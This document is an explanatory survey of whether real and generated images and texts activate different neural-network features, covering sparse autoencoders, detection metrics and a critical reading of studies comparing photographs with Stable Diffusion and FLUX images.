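# Feature activations on real and synthetic inputs as a signal for anomaly detection

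## What is compared: features, synthetic samples and anomalies

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, which reflect patterns in the input such as an edge, a wheel or a phrase in French. Anomaly detection means flagging inputs unlike the ones a system normally handles, such as a chest X-ray sent to a classifier of animal photographs. Many detectors use only the network's final output. Others use the activations from earlier layers, on the assumption that an unusual input should produce unusual activations there. A related question is whether machine-generated images and text also produce unusual activations, even when they look ordinary to a person.

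### From an image to a list of activations

In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) use an image network that they trained to recognise scenes. The network receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values, and successive layers filter and combine those values. Each of the 64 neurons in a late layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The layer therefore represents the photograph as a list of 64 non-negative numbers.

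One of those neurons responds to snowy mountains. Its median activation is 7.05 on pictures of snowy mountains and 0.25 on other pictures. If "active" means above zero, the neuron is active on at least half of those other pictures. Sen Sarma and colleagues also use a stricter rule, which counts a neuron as active only when it reaches 80% of its highest activation on any real image. By that rule, real images in their test have an average of 0.8 active neurons out of 64.

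The same photograph can have dozens of active features or none, depending on the threshold, so any claim that two inputs "activate different features" is relative to a threshold. A low threshold includes faint responses, some of which are probably noise, while a high one excludes nearly everything. Under the 80% rule, a single outlier image can also raise the threshold for all the others.

### Why a single neuron is hard to read

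Unlike the snowy-mountain neuron, some neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers optimised images to excite the neuron, the results showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting some subtle shape they share. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make anomaly detection harder because a high activation fits a cat and a car equally well, so unfamiliar content can produce a familiar-looking list of neuron activations.

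The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed as a hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A layer can store more features than it has neurons if each feature gets a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons, and the directions overlap a little. In an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), two neurons hold three features whose directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), are 120 degrees apart. All three directions include the first neuron. Projecting the pair of activations onto a feature's direction and setting negative results to zero reads that feature back.

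If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Zeroing the negatives gives 1, 0, 0, which is correct. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features are recovered at half strength. If all three are present equally, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and the input is indistinguishable from a blank one. The scheme works as long as features rarely occur together, but it works worst on the rare inputs that combine them, and some anomalies will be inputs like these.

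Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition remains a hypothesis about large networks. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. Whether or not superposition holds, the practical advice is to look at directions as well as neurons, and "feature" here covers both.

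### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody hands the researcher a list of the right directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that estimates them from recorded activations of one layer. Write x for the layer's activations on one input. The encoder computes

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c),

where E is a matrix and b and c are learned offsets. The list z is much longer than x. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, expand 512 numbers into 4,096, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million entries on the language model GPT-4. Each entry of z is the activation of one sparse feature. The decoder then rebuilds the layer:

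x̂ = Dz + b.

Each column of D is a direction, and the rebuilt version, x̂, is the sum of these directions weighted by the entries of z. The difference between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error.

Training has to keep that error small while using few features at a time, and there are two common ways to enforce the second condition. The older one adds an L1 penalty, the sum of all the feature activations, to the loss:

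loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. It also shrinks the strengths of the features that remain active. Suppose one feature of true strength a explains the layer completely. The SAE then minimises (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 5 is recorded as 4.5, and any feature weaker than 0.5 is recorded as zero. Gao and colleagues looked for this shrinkage in trained SAEs by freezing the decoder and the set of active features, then re-optimising only the strengths. In SAEs with the L1 penalty, the strengths rose on average, as expected if the penalty had been reducing them.

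Makhzani and Frey (2013) introduced the alternative, Top-k, in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*. The encoder keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. In Gao and colleagues' test, the strengths in Top-k SAEs showed no such upward drift. However, Top-k can remove a feature that is almost as strong as one it keeps. With k = 2 and candidate values of 4, 3, 2.9 and 0.1, for example, it sets the 2.9 to zero. Features that repeatedly fall outside the top k also stop receiving any training signal and "die", a failure that *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes alongside L1 shrinkage. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE when they used them.

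For anomaly detection, the more important difference is whether the number of active features can vary. A Top-k SAE returns k features for every input, however unusual (or at most k, if a ReLU follows). Suresh and colleagues want to know whether anomalous inputs activate more features than normal ones, so they use only SAEs with an L1 penalty. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) choose Top-k in *Sparsity as a Key* because, they argue, an unfamiliar image may produce many weak activations under an L1 penalty, which would hide the pattern they want to compare. A variant called Batch Top-k lets the number vary between inputs by sharing the budget of active features across a batch during training and applying one fixed threshold afterwards.

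SAEs separate concepts better than a model's original neurons do, but not completely. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) scores each unit by how similar the images that activate it are. One original neuron fired for things as different as cellphones and rulers, while one SAE feature fired for parrots. The best original neuron in each layer tested scored 0.01, while the best feature of a Batch Top-k SAE with no more features than the layer had neurons scored between 0.57 and 0.73. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) reports that, in a test on parts of speech, the categories shared about 38% of their most strongly activated neurons in the original model and still shared about 18% in the SAE. The features an SAE learns also depend on its training data.

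### How two activation patterns can differ

In this example, the top row shows the activations of a layer's five features on a familiar input. The other rows show departures from that pattern. A feature is "active" if its activation is above zero.

| Input | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | F1, F2, F3 |
| Other features active | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | F1, F4, F5 |
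| Same features, other strengths | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | F1, F2, F3 |
| More features active | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | all five |

A detector that only counts active features would miss the second and third rows, and one that only checks which features are active would still miss the third. If the threshold is raised from 0 to 1.5, the familiar input and the input in the last row both keep F1 and F2, so the difference between them disappears. The weakened input keeps only F1, so a difference in strength now looks like a difference in number. The categories are useful, but they depend partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

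Researchers have observed all of these departures. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that images from outside an image classifier's training distribution activate distinct sets of sparse features. Oh and colleagues found that real nature photographs that a classifier had mistaken for plant pots activated the features typical of plant pots, but more weakly than real plant pots did. Suresh and colleagues put a typo into every word of short stories and counted nearly 30% more active features in a small language model. None of these studies compared real inputs with machine-made ones.

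### What synthetic samples are for

A synthetic sample is an input produced by a generative model, an optimisation procedure or a noise process, rather than recorded from the world. Examples include the images that Olah and colleagues optimised to excite a neuron, and pictures from an image generator such as Stable Diffusion. Synthetic samples serve widely different purposes.

The synthetic sample may be what the detector is meant to find. Sen Sarma and colleagues take a real photograph, use Stable Diffusion to generate a scene with the same annotated objects, and compare the 64 activations from each image. Tools for spotting fake images are also built to detect synthetic samples.

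A synthetic sample may stand in for anomalies that nobody has seen yet. For example, a camera on a production line has to catch defects that have not occurred before, so its engineers can paint artificial defects onto pictures of good parts and train a detector on these synthetic anomalies. The detector has to recognise real defects, and it will fail if it has only learned to recognise artefacts of the painting program.

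Synthetic data may also replace training data that is scarce or expensive. Sen Sarma and colleagues list data augmentation, simulating rare scenarios and saving on annotation as reasons to use generated images. Suresh and colleagues trained a small language model on 650 million tokens of TinyStories, a corpus of stories written by GPT-4, so machine-written text is normal input for that model.

Whether an alarm is useful therefore depends on where the detector is used. A detector that flags every Stable Diffusion picture works well in a forensic laboratory but is useless for screening inputs to a classifier whose developers added such pictures to its training set.

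### Generated and out-of-distribution are different properties

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the network's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Both terms are relative to a particular training set and apply regardless of whether a camera or a generator made the input.

A synthetic input is not necessarily out-of-distribution (OOD). For the model that Suresh and colleagues trained on TinyStories, a new GPT-4 story from that corpus is in-distribution. The same story full of typos is OOD, because the training corpus had essentially none. Real photographs can also be OOD. Karmacharya and colleagues test classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and use real photographs from other collections as OOD inputs. A good generated picture of a bedroom may be in-distribution for a scene classifier,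 but Sen Sarma and colleagues warn that generators may favour certain styles, lighting or compositions, so this needs checking case by case. Evidence that a method detects unfamiliar photographs is therefore not direct evidence that it detects generated ones.

Karmacharya and colleagues distinguish two ways for an input to be OOD. In semantic shift, the relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x), changes. In practice this means new kinds of content, such as handwritten digits shown to an ImageNet classifier. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes while the content stays familiar, as in corrupted ImageNet photographs. For a classifier trained on dogs, a generated dog with slightly wrong fur would be a covariate shift, and a generated animal of no known species would be a semantic shift.

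### Two measures of a detector

A detector usually gives each input a score, and in the examples here a higher score means a more anomalous input. Suppose five normal inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five anomalies score 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so guessing gives 50%. Five anomalies and five normal inputs make 25 pairs. The anomalies at 8, 9 and 10 each score higher than all five normal inputs, which gives 15 pairs. Those at 5 and 6 each score higher than every normal input except the one at 7, which adds 8. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 92%.

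FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept at least 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. The "false positives" are anomalies accepted as normal, because the convention is to treat normal as the positive class. With five normal inputs, accepting four would cover only 80%, so the threshold must be 7 to accept all five. The detector then also accepts the anomalies at 5 and 6, so FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%.

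The same ten scores look very good by AUROC (92%) and rather poor by FPR95 (40%) because of a single normal input. If that input scored 4.5 instead of 7, AUROC would rise to 100% and FPR95 would fall to zero.

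## Testing whether generated images activate different features from real ones

A direct test gives a network a photograph and a generated picture of the same thing and compares the activations. The content has to match because a kitchen and a mountain activate different neurons whether the pictures are real or generated. Sen Sarma and colleagues ran the closest test to this, using 793 photographs from SUN2012, a collection of scenes with annotated objects. They found a difference, with very small p-values. It is probably real, but it is small, and moderately blurring real photographs produces a similar one.

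### Pairing photographs with generated scenes

The network is InceptionV3, a standard image classifier, and the 64 neurons are in its last dense layer. Some of the tests use only neurons with a known meaning, so the researchers first labelled as many as they could. They used concept induction, which looks up the objects annotated in the images in a hierarchy of concepts built from Wikipedia. It then searches for a description that fits the images that activate a neuron and excludes those that don't. The researchers then collected web images of the proposed concept. They accepted a label if at least 80% of those images activated the neuron and a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two unpaired groups, showed higher activations for them than for other images.

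This produced 25 labelled neurons, for things such as bathtubs, bridges and desks. The labels are imprecise. The list includes a "skyscraper" neuron that responded to 80% of skyscraper pictures but also to 70% of other pictures, and that failed the Mann-Whitney test (p = 0.16). It also includes a neuron labelled "skyscraper and building" that responded to only 70% of its target pictures.

The researchers made two generated counterparts of each photograph. For the text-guided version, Stable Diffusion XL receives only a prompt that names the type of scene and the annotated objects. For the structure-guided version, Stable Diffusion 1.5 also receives the photograph and alters it moderately, keeping its layout.

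The generated images don't perfectly match the content of the real ones, especially when they are text-guided. The prompt asks for a realistic photo of the scene's "interior", but the network also has neurons for snowy mountains and skyscrapers. If the researchers used the same template for outdoor scenes, some of the generated images probably show the wrong thing. They also report no check that the listed objects appear in the generated images. A missing bathtub would lower the bathtub neuron's activation regardless of how a network processes generated images.

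### The four hypotheses

These tests use the stricter 80% rule for active neurons.

- **Hypothesis 1 (count):** the photograph has more active neurons than its counterpart.
- **Hypothesis 2 (strength):** relevant labelled neurons reach higher values on the photograph. A neuron is relevant if its label matches an object in the photograph or, in a separate version of the test, if the photograph already activates it.
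- **Hypothesis 3 (retention):** of the neurons active for the photograph, fewer are active for the counterpart.
- **Hypothesis 4 (labelled count):** the photograph has more active labelled neurons.

All four use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It subtracts the counterpart's value from the photograph's, drops pairs with no difference, ranks the remaining differences by size, and checks whether the positive ones make up more than their expected share of the rank total. For example, with differences of +3, +1, −2 and 0, it drops the zero and gives the others ranks 3, 1 and 2. The positive ranks add up to 4 and the negative ranks to 2, so the rank-biserial effect size is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the tests that count neurons, the published effect size instead works out to the share of untied pairs in which the photograph has more active neurons, minus the share in which the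 counterpart does.

Sen Sarma and colleagues found support for every hypothesis with both kinds of generated image. They also found that 42 of 64 neurons were "suppressed" (had a lower average activation than on real images) with text-guided images, and 53 of 64 with structure-guided ones.

### Results that the choice of neurons guarantees or inflates

The retention test counts only neurons that are active for the photograph, so the counterpart can never have more active neurons than the photograph. The photograph therefore had more in 100% of the pairs that differed, which gives the maximum effect size of 1.000. Comparing the real photographs with JPEG copies compressed at quality 70 also gives 100% and 1.000.

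The number of neurons that stay active is more informative. A photograph activates 0.803 neurons on average. Of these, 0.480 (60%) stay active after JPEG compression, 0.158 (20%) in structure-guided images, and 0.057 (7%) in text-guided ones. Generated images clearly disturb the strongest activations more than compression does. However, the activation threshold is fragile, because 40% of the active neurons fall below it after ordinary compression, and a second real photograph of a similar room might not retain many either.

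The version of the strength test that selects neurons by their activation has a related problem, regression to the mean. Suppose a neuron's activation on kitchen photographs is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. We select the photographs on which it is at least 4, or 80% of the maximum, and pair each with another kitchen photograph chosen at random. The selected photographs average 4.5 and their partners average 3. The partner is lower in 70% of pairs, equal in 20% and higher in 10%, even though both photographs came from the same camera.

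The reported result is therefore hard to interpret. The photograph had the higher value in 95.9% of text-guided comparisons and 92.4% of structure-guided ones, but some of that is certainly due to selection. Even when the photographs were compared with JPEG copies of themselves, which differ from the originals far less than a new picture does, the original had the higher value 67.7% of the time.

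Selecting neurons by the objects in the photograph avoids this problem and probably gives the study's best evidence. The photograph had the higher value in 65.7% of text-guided comparisons (effect size 0.423) and 74.0% of structure-guided ones (0.664). The corresponding figures were 47.8% for JPEG compression, 50.8% for mild blur and 57.1% for medium blur (0.205). The p-values, which go down to 10⁻⁶⁵, are too small because the test treats 890 comparisons from at most 793 photographs as independent. The effect sizes don't depend on that assumption. It remains unclear whether the generated images contain the objects, but this is less of a concern for the structure-guided images, which start from the photograph.

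### How much the number of active neurons differs

The count test matters most for anomaly detection because it needs no labels. The table gives its results for the original experiment, for degraded copies of the same photographs, and for repeats with ADE20K (another collection of annotated scenes), ResNet50V2 (another image classifier) and the image generator FLUX. The "correct guesses" column is calculated from the published figures, on the assumption that someone sees the activation counts for both images, picks the one with more active neurons as the original photograph, and guesses at random when the counts are equal.

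| Photographs compared with | Pairs | Untied pairs | Photograph has more (untied pairs) | Effect size | Correct guesses | Neurons with lower mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN2012, text-guided Stable Diffusion | 793 | 402 | 60.0% | 0.199 | 55% | 42 of 64 |
| SUN2012, structure-guided Stable Diffusion | 793 | 348 | 68.1% | 0.362 | 58% | 53 of 64 |
| SUN2012, JPEG copies | 793 | 304 | 41.8% | −0.164 | 47% | 12 of 64 |
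| SUN2012, mild blur | 793 | 295 | 51.5% | 0.031 | 51% | 22 of 64 |
| SUN2012, medium blur | 793 | 302 | 60.6% | 0.212 | 54% | 37 of 64 |
| ADE20K, text-guided Stable Diffusion | 1,370 | 399 | 66.7% | 0.333 | 55% | 38 of 64 |
| ADE20K, structure-guided Stable Diffusion | 1,370 | 339 | 55.8% | 0.115 | 51% | 37 of 64 |
| ADE20K, text-guided FLUX | 1,370 | 400 | 71.8% | 0.435 | 56% | 34 of 64 |
| ADE20K, structure-guided FLUX | 1,370 | 329 | 62.6% | 0.252 | 53% | 31 of 64 |

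For the text-guided images in the top row, the photograph has more active neurons in 241 of the 402 untied pairs. Coin tosses would get about 195.5 of the 391 tied pairs right, for a total of 436.5 correct guesses out of 793, or 55%. For the structure-guided images, the same calculation gives 237 plus 222.5 correct guesses, or 58%.

The p-values for these two results are about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻¹². They measure how likely chance would be to produce an imbalance at least this large, and with hundreds of pairs even a slight imbalance is unlikely. If 40 untied pairs had split in the same 60:40 ratio, 24 to 16, chance would produce a split at least that favourable to the photographs about 13% of the time. A working detector's task would also be harder than this guessing game, because it would process one image at a time with no matching photograph for comparison.

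Two details of the count test could bias its result in either direction. The test counts a neuron only if its activation is above zero on both images, so it excludes neurons that fire strongly for the photograph but not at all for its counterpart, even though that is about as clear a difference as possible. The threshold favours the photographs. Each neuron's threshold is 80% of its highest value on a real image, so at least one real image must reach it, but no generated image has to. If those highest values come from the 793 test photographs, this accounts for at least 64 of the photographs' roughly 637 activations before the zero filter. Setting the thresholds on a separate group of photographs would remove this bias.

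Generated images seem to lose many of the photographs' strong activations and gain some others, with a modest net loss. "Suppression" is also an incomplete description, because in 161 text-guided pairs the generated image had more active neurons than the photograph.

### Blur and compression

Medium blur passes all four tests. On the count test its effect size is 0.212, against 0.199 for the text-guided images. Sen Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that strong degradation can imitate generation, but they take the larger p-values for blur as a sign that generated images have a stronger effect. This is weak evidence, because p-values also depend on the number of untied pairs, which was 302 for blur and 402 for the text-guided images. The size of the difference is better evidence. Among untied pairs, the photograph's count exceeds the text-guided image's by 0.54 neurons on average and the blurred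 copy's by 0.33. The strength test with matching labels separates the two further, at 0.423 for text-guided images and 0.205 for blurred copies.

Generated images probably differ from real ones in more than sharpness, but the number of active neurons barely reflects the other differences. A detector that used this number to flag generated images would also flag out-of-focus photographs.

JPEG compression moves the count in the opposite direction, with the compressed copy having more active neurons in 58% of untied pairs. Photographs in public collections are often JPEG files, while generated images often come in a lossless format such as PNG. If the images in this study differed in that way, compression may have raised the photographs' counts, which would partly explain why the generated images have fewer active neurons. The study doesn't rule this out, but saving both images of each pair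 with the same JPEG setting would test it.

### What the repeats add

All four hypotheses held again on ADE20K with both generators, which is useful evidence that the result isn't specific to one classifier. The size of the effect varies a lot, though. On SUN2012, structure-guided images differ more from the photographs than the other generator's images do, while on ADE20K they differ less, as expected of images that start from the original. Sen Sarma and colleagues noticed that structure-guided generation visibly distorts low-resolution photographs, which may explain the larger effect on SUN2012. The repeats changed the photographs and the classifier together, so it's unclear which of the two mattered.

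The claim of widespread suppression does not generalize well. With FLUX, activations fell in 34 and 31 of the 64 neurons. If each neuron were independently as likely to rise as to fall, about 32 would fall, give or take 4. Any drop also counts as suppression, however small, and the smallest in one of the repeats was 0.00007.

On ADE20K, generated images tend to activate labelled neurons, which have recognisable meanings, less than real images do, while some unlabelled neurons respond more and others less. With text-guided FLUX images, average activation was lower for 15 of the 20 labelled neurons but only 19 of the 44 unlabelled ones. With structure-guided FLUX images, it was lower for 14 of the 20 and 17 of the 44, and Stable Diffusion images show a similar split. The pattern may not be general, because on SUN2012 the text-guided images lowered average activation at about the same rate in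 both groups.

### The missing comparison with a second photograph

The degradation controls compare each photograph with an altered copy. No control pairs a photograph with a second real one of the same kind of scene containing the same objects. Two photographs of kitchens differ in lighting, viewpoint and clutter, so their activations will differ too.

The lack of a second photograph affects some tests more than others. On the count test, a second photograph should win about half the untied pairs by symmetry, so a 60:40 split needs some explanation. The retention test and the activation-selected strength test have no such symmetry, so without a second photograph nobody can tell how much of the result comes from generation.

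In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) had already used this kind of baseline to study whether a network processes feature visualisations as it processes photographs. Feature visualisations are another kind of synthetic image, optimised to excite a neuron, like those Olah and colleagues made.

At each layer of the classifier Inception-V1, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations from two images. They did this for photographs of the same class, photographs of different classes, and photographs paired with visualisations of their own class. Then they rescaled the last of these:

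similarity = (s − d) / (m − d),

where s is the correlation between photographs and visualisations, m is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and d is the correlation between photographs of different classes. If m is 0.5, d is 0.3 and s is 0.32, for example, the result is 0.1. A value of 1 means that a cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other. A value of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a picture of an aeroplane does.

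The values were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The test used ten classes with ten visualisations each, but the gap is large, and a large gap has a clear meaning on this scale.

Feature visualisations also tend to produce much larger activations than photographs, the reverse of suppression. Geirhos and colleagues used this difference to add units that stayed at zero for natural images and activated for visualisations, without changing the network's accuracy on photographs. These units are close to ideal anomaly features, although the researchers had to construct them.

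We can learn little from this about realistic generated images, because feature visualisations look obviously different from photographs. A small classifier distinguished the two from their pixels with 99.5% accuracy. The scale still applies to realistic images, so the same calculation on the SUN2012 pairs would show whether a generated kitchen is closer to real kitchens or to unrelated scenes.

### Other networks also separate real and generated images

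Comparing whole patterns of activation usually gives a stronger result than counting active neurons. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes a set of 32,200 synthetic images built to match the content of real ones. A classifier trained on features from V-JEPA, a network trained on video, separated the real and synthetic images with very high confidence, though not perfectly. A network's features can therefore differ between real and synthetic images even if the network was not trained to distinguish them, but detecting the difference this way requires training a classifier on those features.

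Generated images can sometimes be separated from human-made ones without using labels. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) took a mixture of human and generated paintings and computed their output vectors from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. He then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. The two kinds of painting largely separated along the first two directions, so the difference between them is among the largest sources of variation in this mixture.

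The separation largely survived conversion to greyscale and reduction to 112 × 112 pixels, but broke down at 24 × 24. A classifier given labels reached 52% accuracy on crops spanning 10% of an image's shorter side and 94% on crops spanning 40%. These results make it unlikely that fine texture explains the separation.

The human and generated paintings were not paired by content. The human ones are photographs of physical paintings, many from the National Gallery of Art in Washington, while the generated ones were digital from the start. Subject, lighting or photographic reproduction could all contribute to a difference in activations. Asperti tries to rule out file compression by saving every image as PNG and checking that CLIP's output stays the same. But PNG is lossless, so the output could not have changed, and any compression artifacts already in the pixels would remain.

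Generated images can also score higher than the photographs they were matched to. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Relevance Bias*, studied systems that rank images by how well they fit a caption. For each photograph, they merged its five captions into one prompt, generated several candidates with Stable Diffusion, and kept the one closest to the photograph in the feature space of a separate network. Human judges said the photograph matched the caption better in about 46% of cases and the generated image in about 13%, and rated the two equal in the rest. The ranking systems still tended to rank the generated image higher. Xu and colleagues conclude that generated images add some shared information to the network's representation, which raises the relevance score. This evidence concerns whole representations, not single neurons, but it fits poorly with the idea that networks simply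 respond less to generated images.

A network may also have features for generated images because it saw many of them in training. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, trained a linear classifier on the features of DINOv3, a recent network that learned from web images without labels. The classifier's training examples came from one generator, but it averaged 96% accuracy across eight generators. With features from the older DINOv2, it reached 85%. On images collected from social media and forums, accuracy was 94% with DINOv3 and 64% with DINOv2.

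Zhou and colleagues argue that newer networks do better because synthetic images have spread across the web since 2023 and entered the training data. They did not run a controlled training experiment, so this explanation is plausible but not directly proven. If it is right, generated images are partly in-distribution for these networks. The images would be easy to recognise because they are familiar, and an anomaly detector that looks for unfamiliar activations could miss them.

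### Photographs that have passed through a generator's decoder

In the same study, the classifiers that Zhou and colleagues trained could barely detect photographs that had been encoded and decoded by an autoencoder. Most current image generators work in a compressed representation and use the decoder half of an autoencoder to turn the result into pixels. A photograph copied this way looks identical to the original, so their content matches almost perfectly, but the copy has passed through the last stage of a generator.

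*Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) shows that the null result depends on the layer examined and the classifier's training data. Classifiers trained on generated images flagged only 15–25% of the autoencoder copies, in line with the earlier finding. Classifiers trained on the copies themselves flagged 50% of them from DINOv3's final layer and 98% from its intermediate layers. The activations do differ, mostly in the intermediate layers, but a classifier trained on ordinary generated images learns to rely on something else. A study of a single late layer, like the one on SUN2012, could miss much of this difference.

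The trace is also specific to a particular decoder. Pandey measured how far an image's activations move when it goes through an autoencoder. An image from Stable Diffusion has already been through its own decoder, so a second pass hardly changes it. With the threshold set to flag 5% of photographs by mistake, the method detected 94–100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion when it used the exact decoder, but 7–42% when it used near-identical versions of those decoders. This is hard to reconcile with one general feature for "generated".

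His controls would suit the paired experiment. He blurs each photograph until it has lost as much detail as its autoencoder copy, by a pixel-level measure, and includes the blurred version in training as a real image. Without these examples, the share of degraded photographs that the classifier wrongly flags rises to 13–40%. The SUN2012 study used fixed blur strengths, so it's unclear whether "mild" or "medium" blur is the fair comparison for a given generated image.

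He also saves every test image as a JPEG at the same quality setting, because the photographs in GenImage, a common benchmark, are JPEG files and the generated images are PNG files. Zhou and colleagues trained their classifier on GenImage without altering the images, so it may have learned something about compression. Its success on images from social media suggests that compression was not the main thing it learned.

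Image size can mislead in the same way. In Chameleon, a benchmark collected from the web, every photograph is 500 pixels wide, but only 1 of the 11,170 generated images is. On another benchmark, Synthbuster, Pandey matched sizes either by shrinking the photographs or by cropping them. His detector beat a rival by 4.4 points with shrinking but lost by 9.7 points with cropping. The text-guided images for SUN2012 were all 768 × 768 pixels, so resizing may have affected the photograph and the generated image in each pair differently. The structure-guided images kept the original photograph's size.

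### Sparse features in a deepfake detector

The studies described so far use neurons or whole activation vectors. In *The Deepfake Detective*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) looked at sparse features instead. They adapted the image encoder of Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that handles images and text, to classify faces as real or fake, and trained SAEs on five of its layers with 250 real and 250 fake faces. These SAEs have an L1 penalty but are unusually narrow, with one feature for every eight activations in the layer, up to 16,384.

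They then took five real and five fake faces and added four kinds of flaw at increasing severity: warped geometry, inconsistent lighting, blur around the edge of the face, and mismatched colour. They calculated the correlation between each feature's activation and the severity of the flaw. More than 80% of features had a correlation below 0.2 in absolute value, and only a few hundred out of 16,384 exceeded 0.5. One feature tracked warping and another tracked blur. Strengthening selected features improved the detector's accuracy up to a point and weakening them reduced it, so the detector seems to use them.

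Real faces with added flaws activated the same neurons as fake ones. The model was responding to warping and blur, which are common in deepfakes, and the study found no separate feature for fakeness. This fits the result for medium blur on SUN2012. Images from a generator that leaves no such flaws might not activate these features.

The study offers limited evidence on whether real and generated images activate different features. Its model was lightly trained to tell real faces from fake ones, so the results can't show how a network without that training responds. Sahoo and Junkin also don't report how many sparse features differ between the unaltered real and fake faces, which would be the most relevant number. They give inconsistent figures for the share of features active for a typical image, 5–15% in one place and about 21% in another. The dictionary itself may be unreliable because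 it has up to 16,384 features but was trained on only 500 images.

### Comparing whole sets of images

Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *LatentDiff*, offer a method that could supply the missing number, although they built it for another purpose. It takes two sets of images, passes both through CLIP and an SAE, and compares each sparse feature's distribution of activations in set A with its distribution in set B. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

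JSD = ½ KL(A ‖ M) + ½ KL(B ‖ M),

where M is the average of the two distributions and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution departs from another. The result is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for distributions that never overlap. A feature that is active in 10% of one set and 30% of the other, considering only whether it is active, scores about 0.05. The sign of the difference in means then shows which set activates the feature more.

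The divergence picks up differences that a count of suppressed neurons would miss. Suppose a feature's activation is always 2 on photographs, but on generated images it is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. Its mean is 2 in both sets, so it doesn't count as suppressed, but its divergence is 1.

Flora and colleagues tested the method mainly on photographs. They made pairs of image sets that differ in one kind of content, such as dogs with motorcycles in one set and dogs with surfboards in the other. The distinctive images made up as little as 5% of a set. They took the five leading features from each set and measured how similar the best feature's name was to the correct answer. The average similarity was 0.55, against 0.30 for an earlier method that writes captions for a sample of the images. On more than a million ImageNet photographs, where the missing content could be about 1% of the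 total, it was 0.41. These results show that sparse features can reveal a small difference in content between large sets of real images. The method has not yet been tested on whether they reveal the difference between a photograph and a generated picture of the same scene.

Such a test should use the divergence between two random halves of the same collection of photographs as its baseline, because the halves will differ somewhat by chance. It would also need to change which features the method discards. Because the method aims to name differences in words, it drops the half of the features that respond least consistently to one kind of image, along with the most active 10%. A trace left by a decoder may have no name, and the features that respond to it could be among those dropped.

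## Finding the features that separate machine-written from human-written text

Researchers have published lists of the sparse features that best separate machine-written text from human-written text, but no equivalent lists have been published for images. The detection studies below train on labelled examples of both kinds of text. They can show which features differ, but a detector for unknown anomalies would not have those labels.

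### From a text to a ranked list of features

A language model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for each one. An SAE turns each list into a list of sparse features, so a text of 300 tokens yields 300 lists. Researchers pool these into one list per text. If a feature's activations on a four-token text are 0, 3, 0 and 1, its pooled value is 4 if they take the sum, 3 if they take the maximum, and 1 if they take the mean or use only the last token. The sum tends to grow with the length of the text, and using only the last token can leave out nearly everything in it.

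The next step is to rank the features by how well they separate the two classes. A simple ranking uses the difference between averages:

score of feature j = |average of j on machine texts − average of j on human texts|.

Researchers can also train a classifier on all the features and see which ones it relies on, or test each feature as a classifier by itself. They then work out what the top features respond to, usually by reading the texts that activate them most.

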